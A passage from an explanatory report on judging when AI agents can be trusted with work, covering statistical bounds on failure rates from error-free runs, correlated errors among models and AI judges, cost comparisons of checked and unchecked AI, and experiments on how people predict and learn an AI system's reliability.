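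Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of trials without a failure needed to bound the failure rate, which is 29 for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The same arithmetic explains why driverless cars need so many miles to demonstrate their safety. For an accountant with six error-free months, the upper bound on the monthly error rate is 39%.

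Managers trust accountants after six clean months anyway, and the ability model is a large part of the reason. They have also seen the accountant do other work, and if one ability lies behind all of it, every success is evidence about every task. Without that assumption, a success is evidence only about its own type of task. Suppose an agent has done 300 tasks without a failure, 30 of each of ten types. If future tasks arrive in the same mix, its overall failure rate is probably below 1%. For any one type, the bound is about 10%, because it rests on only 30 runs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety monitoring, likewise notes that the rule applies to subgroups such as age groups. A manager who wants to be 95% sure about all ten types at once has to accept a bound of about 16% for each.

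The agent could then have a failure rate of nearly 10% on foreign-currency reconciliations and still have gotten all 30 right, although the chance of that would be about 4%. If the manager plans to let it work alone specifically on these reconciliations, the 270 successes on other work may be of little help.

The bound also assumes that the manager fixed the number of runs in advance. A manager who keeps testing until an agent gets 30 runs in a row right will eventually see that result from almost any agent. Restarting the count is reasonable after a real repair, but not after a failure the manager has decided to treat as a fluke. A restart is necessary after an update to the underlying model, because the old runs came from a different system.

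Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn against treating an upper bound on a failure rate as an estimate. Using the bound to calculate costs can lead to bad decisions, even though it seems prudent. An alternative that goes back to Laplace treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start. After *n* successes in a row, the estimated chance that the next run fails is then 1/(*n* + 2). After 300 clean runs this is 0.33%, a third of the bound. The starting assumption is arbitrary, and a manager who knows how similar agents have done should use that knowledge instead.

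### Failures nobody has seen yet

A firm can often address an error it has found, for example by adding a check for contract lawyers' fees, but errors it has never seen are harder to prepare for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next run will contain a kind of failure that has not yet come up, in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Ecologists have the same problem when they ask how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they have not caught before. The classic estimate, from 1953, is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the total number of animals caught. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find.

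Li and colleagues give an upper bound on the chance of seeing a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks the results, so the tester can stop as soon as it is low enough. The researchers tried it on records of real sessions with AI coding agents, in which another AI system had identified the failures and sorted them into 538 kinds. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. By comparison, 29 trials without a failure are enough to show that failures of any kind occur less than 10% of the time. The coding agents failed far too often for that test to work, and in so many different ways that new kinds of failure became rare only slowly. The 3,045 figure also depends on how finely one divides failures into kinds.

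The guarantee holds only if the test tasks come from the same mix as the real work, or if the tester knows how the two mixes differ and can reweight the results. Beta testers, for instance, may use a system quite differently from later customers.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, ask how many answers a human expert must grade before a firm can release others unchecked. In their setting, one AI system produces an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first system may try again. The firm chooses the passing score and the maximum number of attempts. Allowing more attempts always lets more answers through, but raising the passing score does not guarantee that the released answers are better, because the scorer can make systematic errors.

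The number of expert judgements required grows with the inverse square of the margin, which is the gap between the AI's true error rate and the highest rate the firm will accept. Halving the margin therefore requires about four times as many judgements. Suppose the firm accepts errors in 5% of released answers and uses the simplest possible test, 59 answers without an error. An AI with a true error rate of 1.2% passes about half the time. An AI with an error rate of 4% is also good enough, but it passes only 9% of the time, hardly more often than one with an error rate slightly above 5%. The firm needs many more judgements to tell those two AIs apart.

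Cho and Sun tested their method on questions about financial reports, with an acceptable error rate of 5%. As expert judgements accumulated, the share of questions that the system could answer without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, although the AI itself did not change. The error rate among released answers stayed around 1.2%. Simple rules that released answers after repeated high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. Cho and Sun also prove that, in the worst case, no number of extra AI runs can replace the expert judgements, because the runs measure only how often answers pass the scorer, not how often they are right.

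### When failures come together

All of these counts assume that one failure makes the next no more likely. Failures of AI systems tend to come together, and the evidence is then worth less than the number of runs suggests. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, *n* results carry as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives a related formula in which the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.05, a million runs count as no more than 20 independent ones. Even at 0.01, 300 clean runs count as only about 75, which raises the 3/*n* bound from 1% to roughly 4%.

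Repeated runs on the same task give less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. The correlation between runs on the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty level. If a manager tests an agent on ten reconciliations, 30 times each, the 300 runs at those correlations give about as much information as 13 to 31 runs on different reconciliations. Each repeat adds less when the agent is more consistent. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend using a fixed budget to test more tasks with fewer repeats of each. Repeats are still the only way to find out whether an agent is consistent.

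Copies of an agent are also repeated runs of it. A firm's ten accountants have different training and bad habits, but if the firm uses ten copies of one agent that handles foreign currency incorrectly, every client with foreign currency will have the same error in the same month. If each copy fails on 10% of tasks and the correlation between two copies' failures is 0.6, the second copy will fail on 64% of the tasks that the first got wrong.

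Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than it would if their errors were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another. Guessing at random among the wrong answers would have produced matches a third of the time on the first set and 13% on the second. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, models will be less able to make up for each other's errors as they improve.

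More recent results support the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provides no way to identify which model is right.

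*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula above to nine models from seven families. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Changing the wording of the instructions or the randomness of the output made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

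People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimates that ten human judgements per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a defensible reading that the models share but most people don't counts as a shared error. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten other AI judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. In both studies, a panel of AI judges was worth well under half as many independent ones.

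This matters most when a firm has one AI system check another. Suppose the first gets 10% of reconciliations wrong and the second misses what it should catch on 10%. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of reconciliations. If they fail on the same reconciliations, the figure is 10%, and if their failures never overlap, it is zero. *R-BED* recommends working with the whole range from 0% to 10% unless there is evidence of independence. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

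### Unchecked AI, checked AI or a human

Once the manager has a success rate for the agent on one type of task, they must still decide whether to let the agent work unchecked, have someone check its work, or give the task to a person.

Let a person's work on the task cost 100, and let the person get it right 98% of the time. An error that gets through costs 1,000. Checking the agent's work costs 20 and catches 80% of its errors, and a person then redoes the task correctly for another 100. The agent itself costs nothing to run. If the agent's failure rate is *f*, the expected costs per task are:

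- human: 100 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 120
- unchecked AI: 1,000*f*
- checked AI: 20 + *f* × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 20 + 280*f*

| AI success rate | Unchecked AI | Checked AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 23 | 120 |
| 97% | 30 | 28 | 120 |
| 90% | 100 | 48 | 120 |
| 80% | 200 | 76 | 120 |
| 64% | 360 | 121 | 120 |
| 50% | 500 | 160 | 120 |

Checking an agent's work is worthwhile if the agent succeeds on less than about 97% of tasks. Below about 64%, however, the check finds so many errors that giving the work to a person from the start costs less. Between those figures, the best arrangement is to use the agent and check its work, even though it is clearly worse than the person.

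The thresholds depend on the cost of an error and the share of errors the check catches. If an error costs 10,000, as it might in filed accounts, checking is worthwhile up to a success rate of 99.7%, and the human is cheaper than the agent below 87%. If an error costs 200, those thresholds fall to 75% and 30%. If the check catches only 40% of errors instead of 80%, checking is worthwhile only when the agent's success rate is between about 84% and 94%.

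To stop checking in the original example, the manager needs a failure rate below 2.8%. Proving that with the 95% bound takes 107 clean runs of that type of task. As a best guess, Laplace's rule gives a chance of failure below 2.8% after only 35, and the cost comparison should strictly use the best guess. A manager who has reason to distrust it, for instance because failures cluster, will want closer to 107 runs. By either standard, 30 clean runs of each of ten types are not enough to stop checking any of them.

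A manager who knows only an agent's average success rate can also miss a cheaper way to assign the work. Suppose the agent succeeds on 99% of dollar reconciliations and 61% of an equal number in foreign currency, for an average of 80%. A manager who knows only the average has all the agent's work checked, at a cost of 76 per task. If the manager knew both rates, they would let the agent do the dollar reconciliations unchecked and give the foreign-currency ones to a person, which would lower the average cost to 65 per task.

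### What the cost comparison omits

The comparison treats checking as a fixed procedure that catches 80% of errors, but in practice someone decides how carefully to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a model with almost the same costs, in which a worker chooses whether to delegate a task and how much effort to spend checking the result. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. Work that a person redoes can also be wrong. If the person gets it right 98% of the time, the lower threshold in the example rises from 64% to 66% and the upper one hardly changes.

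Their main result is that behaviour can change abruptly. The worker's best choice is nearly always to delegate every task of a given kind or none, so a tiny difference in the AI's quality or the worker's skill at checking can switch the worker from one to the other. In the example, a similar switch happens at the upper threshold of 97%. Just below it, the manager has everything checked, and errors reach the client on about 0.6% of tasks. Just above it, the manager stops checking, and errors reach the client on 2.8% of tasks, about five times as many, although the expected cost is the same.

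The worker's interests may also differ from the firm's. Suppose the worker bears the full cost of checking (20) and redoing (100) in their own time, but only 200 of the 1,000 that an error costs the firm. This worker will stop checking once the agent is right 75% of the time, whereas the firm wants checking to continue until 97%. With an agent at 80%, the worker's choice costs the firm 200 per task instead of 76, even if the worker is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI. Huang and colleagues conclude that access to AI can make workers who check well more valuable to their employers and workers who check badly less valuable than before. For some workers, a better AI increases this loss in value because it leads them to check less.

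The comparison also assumes that the manager knows the success rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who misjudge it. Each worker divides limited time among projects. The more capable workers think the AI is, the less effort they put into each project and the more projects they take on. If they judge the AI correctly, a better AI always increases the combined output of worker and AI. If they underrate it, a better AI still increases output, but more slowly, because they keep putting in effort the AI no longer needs. If they overrate it, a better AI can reduce output over a certain range.

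The same thing can happen in the cost example. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and the manager believes it succeeds on 96%. The manager still has the agent's work checked, at a cost of 48. A new version succeeds on 94% of tasks, but the manager believes the rate is 98% and drops the check, which raises the cost to 60. The firm is worse off even though the agent has improved and the manager's error has shrunk from six percentage points to four.

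Misjudgements that don't cross a threshold do no harm in this example. A manager who thinks the agent is right 80% of the time, when it is really right 95% of the time, still makes the correct decision to have the work checked. This is partly because the example has only three options. In Qi and Wang's model, effort varies continuously, and any misjudgement reduces what people and AI produce together. It doesn't always reduce the firm's profit, however. Workers who underrate the AI take more care than they would if they judged it accurately, and since the firm pays for the AI on every project, it may prefer fewer projects done more carefully. Correcting people who underrate AI can therefore reduce profit, while correcting people who overrate it is especially valuable.

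Checkers may also miss a larger share of errors as the agent improves. At a success rate of 97%, a checker who reviews 100 reconciliations finds only two or three errors. Qi and Wang cite Bastani and Cachon, who show that a more reliable AI can make it harder for a firm to give people a reason to stay vigilant. The 80% catch rate would then vary with the agent's reliability, and it is likely to be lowest for agents near the upper threshold, where the decision to keep checking is closest.

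The three options also differ in what the manager learns about the agent. If a person does the task, nobody learns how the agent would have done. If the agent works unchecked, the manager learns only of the errors that surface on their own. Qi and Wang describe an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, for similar reasons. A manager can get some of the missing evidence by checking a random one in twenty of the tasks that the agent would otherwise do alone. This adds an average of 1 to the cost of each of these tasks, and after 2,000 of them the manager has 100 checked results from the actual mix of work.

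## Laboratory experiments: how people predict AI and human performance

In a laboratory, researchers know the right answer to every task and control what participants see, so they can compare what people expect of a system with what it does. In these experiments, people have predicted other people's performance better than that of AI systems, partly because they expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for AI too. How quickly they correct such expectations depends a good deal on whether anyone tells them when the AI was wrong.

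### Guessing how a landing will end

In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), 119 students each played 30 rounds of a video game in which the player has to land a spaceship between two flags. Most of them never landed once. The students then watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by an AI system and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped between halfway and three quarters of the way through, and the student had to guess whether the landing would succeed. Correct guesses could earn money, but the students did not learn during the experiment which guesses were correct.

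The AI was a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. It tended to land the ship outside the flags and slide it along the ground into place, whereas people usually steady the ship above the target and then descend. The researchers picked recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often, so that only their flying styles differed.

The students correctly predicted the outcome of about 67% of the human's landings and about 58% of the AI's. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, predicting success every time would have been right 60% of the time. Watching at least half of the AI's flight therefore gave the students no advantage over that rule, although they couldn't have known how well it would do. Some students knew whether the human or the AI was flying, but this made no difference. The problem seems to have been the AI's unfamiliar way of flying rather than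 the fact that it was an AI.

The students did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI, and estimated their own accuracy at about 60% for both pilots. Students who had played the game well predicted no better than the rest, but they rated their accuracy higher, by about two percentage points for every ten points of landing success. If accountants are similar, being good at reconciliations won't by itself help a manager predict which ones an agent will get wrong.

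The experiment had only one AI and one human operator. An AI that flew more like a person might have been as easy to predict as the human operator. The students were also judging attempts already under way, which is closer to supervising work than to deciding who should do it.

### From one answer to another

Before delegating a task to an AI system, a manager has usually seen it do a different task and has to generalise from that. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models, covering subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

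For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not revise their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would lead people to revise, and concentrated the survey on those. Given one pair that had led people to revise and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. This implies that people generalise in fairly consistent ways. BERT predicts that people revise more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

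This fits the ability model only when the subjects are related. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in mathematics as closely linked to ability in physics, but not to ability in literature.

People can generalise consistently and still be wrong. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, and its user learns this and gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Its user assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the more capable model answers a third of its questions wrong, while the less capable one makes no mistakes.

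The researchers then scored eight language models on how well people's expectations would match the models' answers, using BERT to predict those expectations. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the small model Alpaca lowest, at 0.466. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, as it would for someone who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it will be right, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, because people who see a good answer expect others that the model can't give.

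The reversal is small, and with 500 sampled pairs of questions it may be due to chance. Because errors are weighted so heavily, the score almost entirely measures how much people would doubt answers that turn out wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 mean that people would give either model a little over a 60% chance of answering correctly on questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 made far fewer errors than Alpaca, but people would have been no better at predicting them. All eight models are now obsolete, and people may have learned to generalise differently since.

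### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Human projection means predicting an AI system's performance from what is easy or hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux tested for this in December 2023 with their set of school mathematics problems. They asked 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person had done and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT had done, without telling either group about the other. Each participant first tried to solve ten problems, then estimated the chance that the person or ChatGPT had got each one right. Participants earned a bonus for accurate estimates.

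Difficulty is again the percentage of people who got a problem wrong, so people's actual success rate falls by ten points for every ten-point rise in difficulty. Over the same rise, participants' estimates of success fell by about 6.5 points for people and about 3.2 points for ChatGPT.

On average, participants expected ChatGPT 3.5 to solve 80% of the problems, and it solved 82%. But they gave it about a 90% chance on the problems people found easiest and 65% on the hardest, when it got roughly 80% right at every level. A manager with the same beliefs would check the hard problems too much and the easy ones too little. ChatGPT 3.5 is now outdated, but the experiment still shows how people predict AI performance.

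The slope for ChatGPT was half as steep as the slope for people. Participants may have projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT only in part, or they may have thought it was better at mathematics, since someone who expects a very able solver expects fewer failures even on hard problems. To separate these explanations, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. These participants' estimates for people fell by 3.5 points for every ten points of difficulty, almost the same as the estimates for ChatGPT. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from higher expectations of AI in general.

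Participants also saw whether the person or ChatGPT had solved one more problem, and could then revise an estimate. As the ability model predicts, a success raised the estimate more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered it more if the problem was easy. For ChatGPT, Dreyfuss and Raux's coefficients imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest, while a failure on an easy problem lowered it by only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. For people, the differences were 16 and 11 points.

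Assuming that tasks hard for people are also hard for an AI can be reasonable for someone who knows little about how the system works. Dreyfuss and Raux treat this projection as the result of combining a vague impression of what is hard for the AI with much better knowledge of what is hard for people. It gives good predictions when similar tasks are hard for both, but the user may have no easy way to tell whether that is the case.

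### All or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux model a firm that assumes AI will struggle with the same tasks as people, and so uses AI for everything or for nothing. A firm that uses no AI sees no AI results, so nothing corrects its low opinion of AI. If it tries AI on one of the two kinds of task in the model, it soon extends AI to both or drops it, depending on the results. As AI improves, such a firm adopts it too late and then uses it too widely.

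To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI solved 66% of each type. For each problem, the participant chose a person or the AI to solve it, then saw whether that choice succeeded. At the end, each participant decided who should do ten more problems of each type. The best choice was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI.

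One group worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group had the same AI, but the instructions called it a black box and described it in neutral terms. In the Morgan group, 34% gave all the problems to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The share who chose the best split was 55% in the Morgan group and 73% in the black-box group.

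These percentages come from 117 people, so the difference in full adoption is about 20 people against 9. In an earlier round with 309 people, the neutral presentation also reduced full adoption, but it did not lead more people to the best split. Many of those participants had misjudged which set was harder for people. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the sets by school level in the second round. The neutral presentation also made people expect less of the AI from the start, though adjusting for this did not remove the difference.

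More than half of the people who worked with Morgan still divided the work correctly, although in the model a firm that fully projects human difficulty would never keep doing so. Some of the others may have been unlucky. Someone who tried the AI on 15 of the easy problems and people on the other 15 would have had about a 17% chance of seeing the AI do better and a 12% chance of seeing a tie, even though people are better on average. The mistake also lost them few correct answers. Giving everything to the AI yields 13.2 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best split and 10.1 for using only people. Sixty trials are not many for detecting a difference of 12 percentage points, and a manager may have fewer.

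### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux's last experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey looks for the closest match to a parent's question in a library of answers that people have checked, so when it makes a mistake, it gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps the parent, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

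The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real conversations with Dewey. The first three contained useful answers and the last two useless ones. For the first group, the useless answers were misunderstandings that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable for a person. The second group saw equally useless answers that parents had rated as much less reasonable, and their estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 49% of the first group chose Dewey, compared with 39% of the second. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey.

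Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as an error, because most of Dewey's answers are useful and its matching software measures similarity differently than a parent would. But the trial doesn't show whether chatbots that make odd mistakes also make more mistakes overall. If they do, the parents' caution was reasonable. An odd mistake is less likely to mislead anyone, though, since a parent who asked about car seats will notice an answer about baby food.

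Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find a similar reaction in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, but didn't. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The bidding rules made it best to offer exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

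More failures lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures were on simple or complex diagrams made a difference of about one cent, which could easily be chance.

This result conflicts less with Dreyfuss and Raux than it appears to. In their mathematics experiment, the difficulty of a failed problem shifted beliefs about ChatGPT by about 5 points, and a 5-point change in the chance of winning 50 cents is worth 2.5 cents. The diagram experiment can't rule out an effect of that size. Its simple and complex diagrams may also have differed less in difficulty than the easiest and hardest mathematics problems. Some participants could also have learned where the tool failed with little change in the average bid, if they bid less for those diagrams but more for the others.

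As another explanation, Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care more about whether they can tell where a tool will fail than about whether it fails like a person. People readily use calculators, for example, though calculators are quite unlike people. In their experiment, the failures were easy to see and all fell at one end of the difficulty range, and participants saw a summary afterwards. Managers see a much less clear pattern in the failures of most agents.

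The participants also reacted weakly to the failures themselves. For someone who cares only about expected winnings, a tool that works 90% of the time is worth 45 cents and one that works half the time is worth 25. Participants bid 27 cents for the first, and 21 cents after five failures. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own part may explain why they bid 27 cents instead of 45. But if those doubts had lowered the bids after five failures by the same proportion, participants would have bid 15 cents.

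### Beliefs that carry over

Someone who uses one AI system for many jobs may carry expectations from one job to the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes an experiment on this with 240 American adults. Each worked with the same AI assistant on checking grammar, planning a day of travel and answering questions about pictures, in varying order. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

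A participant who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher than another participant's started the next task about 3 to 4 points higher. Once the researchers accounted for this belief, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference.

Carrying over a third of one's opinion of an AI system from one task to the next may be sensible. If AI systems differ in general quality, good grammar checking is some evidence of good travel planning. The researchers call the carryover irrational and say that a rational person would start afresh with each task, but this is too strict, since participants had no way of knowing that the script made the tasks unrelated. The finding is more worrying for a manager whose agent does well at one job and badly at another, because success at the first will raise the manager's expectations of the second.

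Beliefs also changed slowly within each task. Bayes' rule specifies how far a belief should move after new evidence, which depends on how firmly the person holds it. The researchers measured this firmness before each task by asking participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Suppose someone starts at 70% and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen seven successes and three failures. One more failure should lower it to 7/11, or 64%. On average, participants' beliefs moved about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

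The effect of slow updating accumulates over several questions. If the same person saw the AI get only three out of ten grammar questions right, Bayes' rule would lower their estimate of its accuracy from 70% to 50%. If they updated only half as much, their estimate would still be 60%, twice the AI's true success rate. Participants delegated more often if they thought the AI was more accurate, and less often if they were confident in their own ability.

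### People who don't move at all

Participants could have adjusted half as far on average because all 240 made small adjustments, or because some adjusted fully and others did not adjust at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed their data from the same experiment in *The Belief Update Gate* to find out which. The participant's stated belief did not change at all after 67.3% of the rounds. When it did change, the average adjustment was 95% of what Bayes' rule required.

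That second figure overstates how well people learn, because it leaves out anyone who made a small adjustment in their head but didn't move the slider, while keeping the larger adjustments. Biswas and colleagues say that it doesn't show near-perfect learning. People who left the slider alone may have learned nothing, but they may also have been rounding to the nearest ten or been tired of answering the same question for the thirtieth time.

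Some of the unchanged reports do seem to reflect a failure to learn. Participants who never changed a report in all 30 rounds had seen feedback just as surprising as everyone else's. Their beliefs stayed about 30 percentage points away from the AI's true accuracy, while the other participants' beliefs started about as far away and ended 21 points away. None of the measured participant characteristics, including knowledge of AI and trust in automation, clearly predicted whose beliefs would stay the same on a task. People were more likely to change a report when the AI's result was far from what they had expected, and somewhat more likely in the first three rounds than later.

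The distinction affects what a firm could do about slow learning. More evidence would eventually correct a manager who adjusts only half as much as the evidence warrants, but it may do little for one who has stopped adjusting. A running count of the agent's errors might work better for the second manager. Biswas and colleagues suggest testing such summaries but haven't yet done so.

### When nobody says what was right

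In all of those rounds, participants saw the correct answer straight away. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who got such feedback with people who didn't. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, the language model GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was right always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student learned the correct answer. In the fifth, the adviser argued against the student's own answer in every group.

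In the fifth conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of students. The adviser with a mixed record persuaded 80%, and the one that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61%. With two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because students can choose the opposite answer. The students had noticed the errors, and in a survey afterwards they rated that adviser as often incorrect.

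The fifth question was one the student had been least sure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. On the earlier questions, which students had answered confidently, the always-wrong adviser's success had fallen to 35% by the fourth conversation. So feedback worked, but less well where students had no firm opinion of their own. A good record could also mislead students. When the adviser that had always been right argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, it convinced 23 of 24 students (96%).

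People followed helpful advisers more often than unhelpful ones only when they got feedback. Across the four experiments, people with feedback followed helpful advisers 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%, compared with 38% and 48% for people without it. People without feedback could still have noticed contradictions or statements they knew to be false, but these clues were not enough for them to tell which advisers were helpful. In general, advisers were no more convincing when they argued for the truth, except with people who were already very confident of their answer.

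Another of the experiments compared AI advisers with human ones. When participants received feedback, they followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and the person's 65%. A record of helpful advice also increased reliance on the AI more than reliance on the person. A manager who gives an AI agent and a new accountant the same six-month trial may end up trusting the agent more, even if their results were equally good.

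An adviser that is always wrong and argues for its errors on instruction is an extreme case. An ordinary agent is mostly right and isn't told to mislead people. Its errors should be harder to learn about because each check is less likely to find one. Most delegated work also provides less feedback than the students had. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually consult AI about things they don't know, so they can't easily spot an error. The outcome of financial or career advice may take years to appear, and it depends on much besides the advice.

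*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of people making decisions with help from AI, to see how often researchers give participants a chance to learn. Only ten of the studies gave participants the correct answers. A typical study had 30 trials in a single session, with no practice.

On average, the people and AI in these studies did worse together than the better of the two would have done alone. Berger and colleagues found a shortfall of 0.17 standard deviations without feedback and a gain of 0.12 with it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, the difference was larger, from a shortfall of 0.31 without feedback to a gain of 0.30 with it. One possible reason is that a plausible explanation makes people follow the AI more, and only feedback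 shows them when they shouldn't. But none of the 74 studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the difference may come from the tasks. Feedback is easiest to give on tasks with clear-cut answers, and people may work better with AI on those tasks anyway.

### Students, online participants and managers

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or people who take online studies for a few dollars. They had no reputation at stake, and most finished within an hour. Managers have more reason to concentrate and more time to learn, and they can ask colleagues or test an agent themselves. They also know the work. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the more confident people were in their first answer, the less often the adviser talked them out of it. An experienced accountant should be harder to mislead about cost advances than a psychology student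 about physics. But the spaceship experiment suggests that expertise may help less with foreseeing errors than with recognising them.

A scripted AI lets researchers fix its success rate and calculate exactly what a participant should believe after each round, which they could not do with a live system whose accuracy keeps changing. But the script also removes much of what a manager needs to learn. In the experiment with three tasks, the AI's errors fell at random within each task, so participants could learn that it was poor at grammar but not which sentences it would get wrong. The experiment therefore measured how fast people learn the AI's average accuracy on each task. To find the capability boundary within a job, a manager has to notice what the errors have in common, for example that they involve foreign currency, and these experiments contain little evidence on how well people do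 that. The two experiments that varied difficulty come closest, but the researchers had already sorted the tasks by school level or by the complexity of the diagram.

Of these results, the slow learning probably applies best to managers, because it occurred even under good conditions. Participants saw the right answer within seconds, and each result was clearly a success or a failure. A manager who delegates one reconciliation a month would need ten months to see as many results as participants saw in one task, and would learn of the agent's errors only if someone checked the work.

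## Experiments on real work and on what people expected of AI

Professionals also misjudge AI in their own line of work, even though they know their tasks far better than most laboratory participants know theirs. They may be wrong about whether the AI can do a task or, separately, about whether using it will save time. Asking a chatbot to add 27 and 56 can take longer than mental arithmetic, even if the chatbot is always correct. A coding agent that often fails can still save time if its failures are quick to spot.

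### Consultants and the jagged frontier

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports how 758 of the firm's consultants worked with and without GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI, and was then randomly assigned to do a similar task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in how to write instructions for it. The firm told supervisors which consultants came in the top 20%, and the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that affects the annual bonus.

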